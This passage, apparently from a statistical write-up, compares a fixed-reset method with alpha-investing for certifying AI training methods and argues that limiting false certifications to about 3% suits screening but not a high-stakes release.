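| Resets to the same amount each time | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

Alpha-investing kept false certifications to about 3% of all certifications, and it is designed to limit only that share. That may be good enough for choosing which training methods to study further, since the chosen methods will be tested again. It would be a poor standard for releasing a system when a single false certification could cause a catastrophe.
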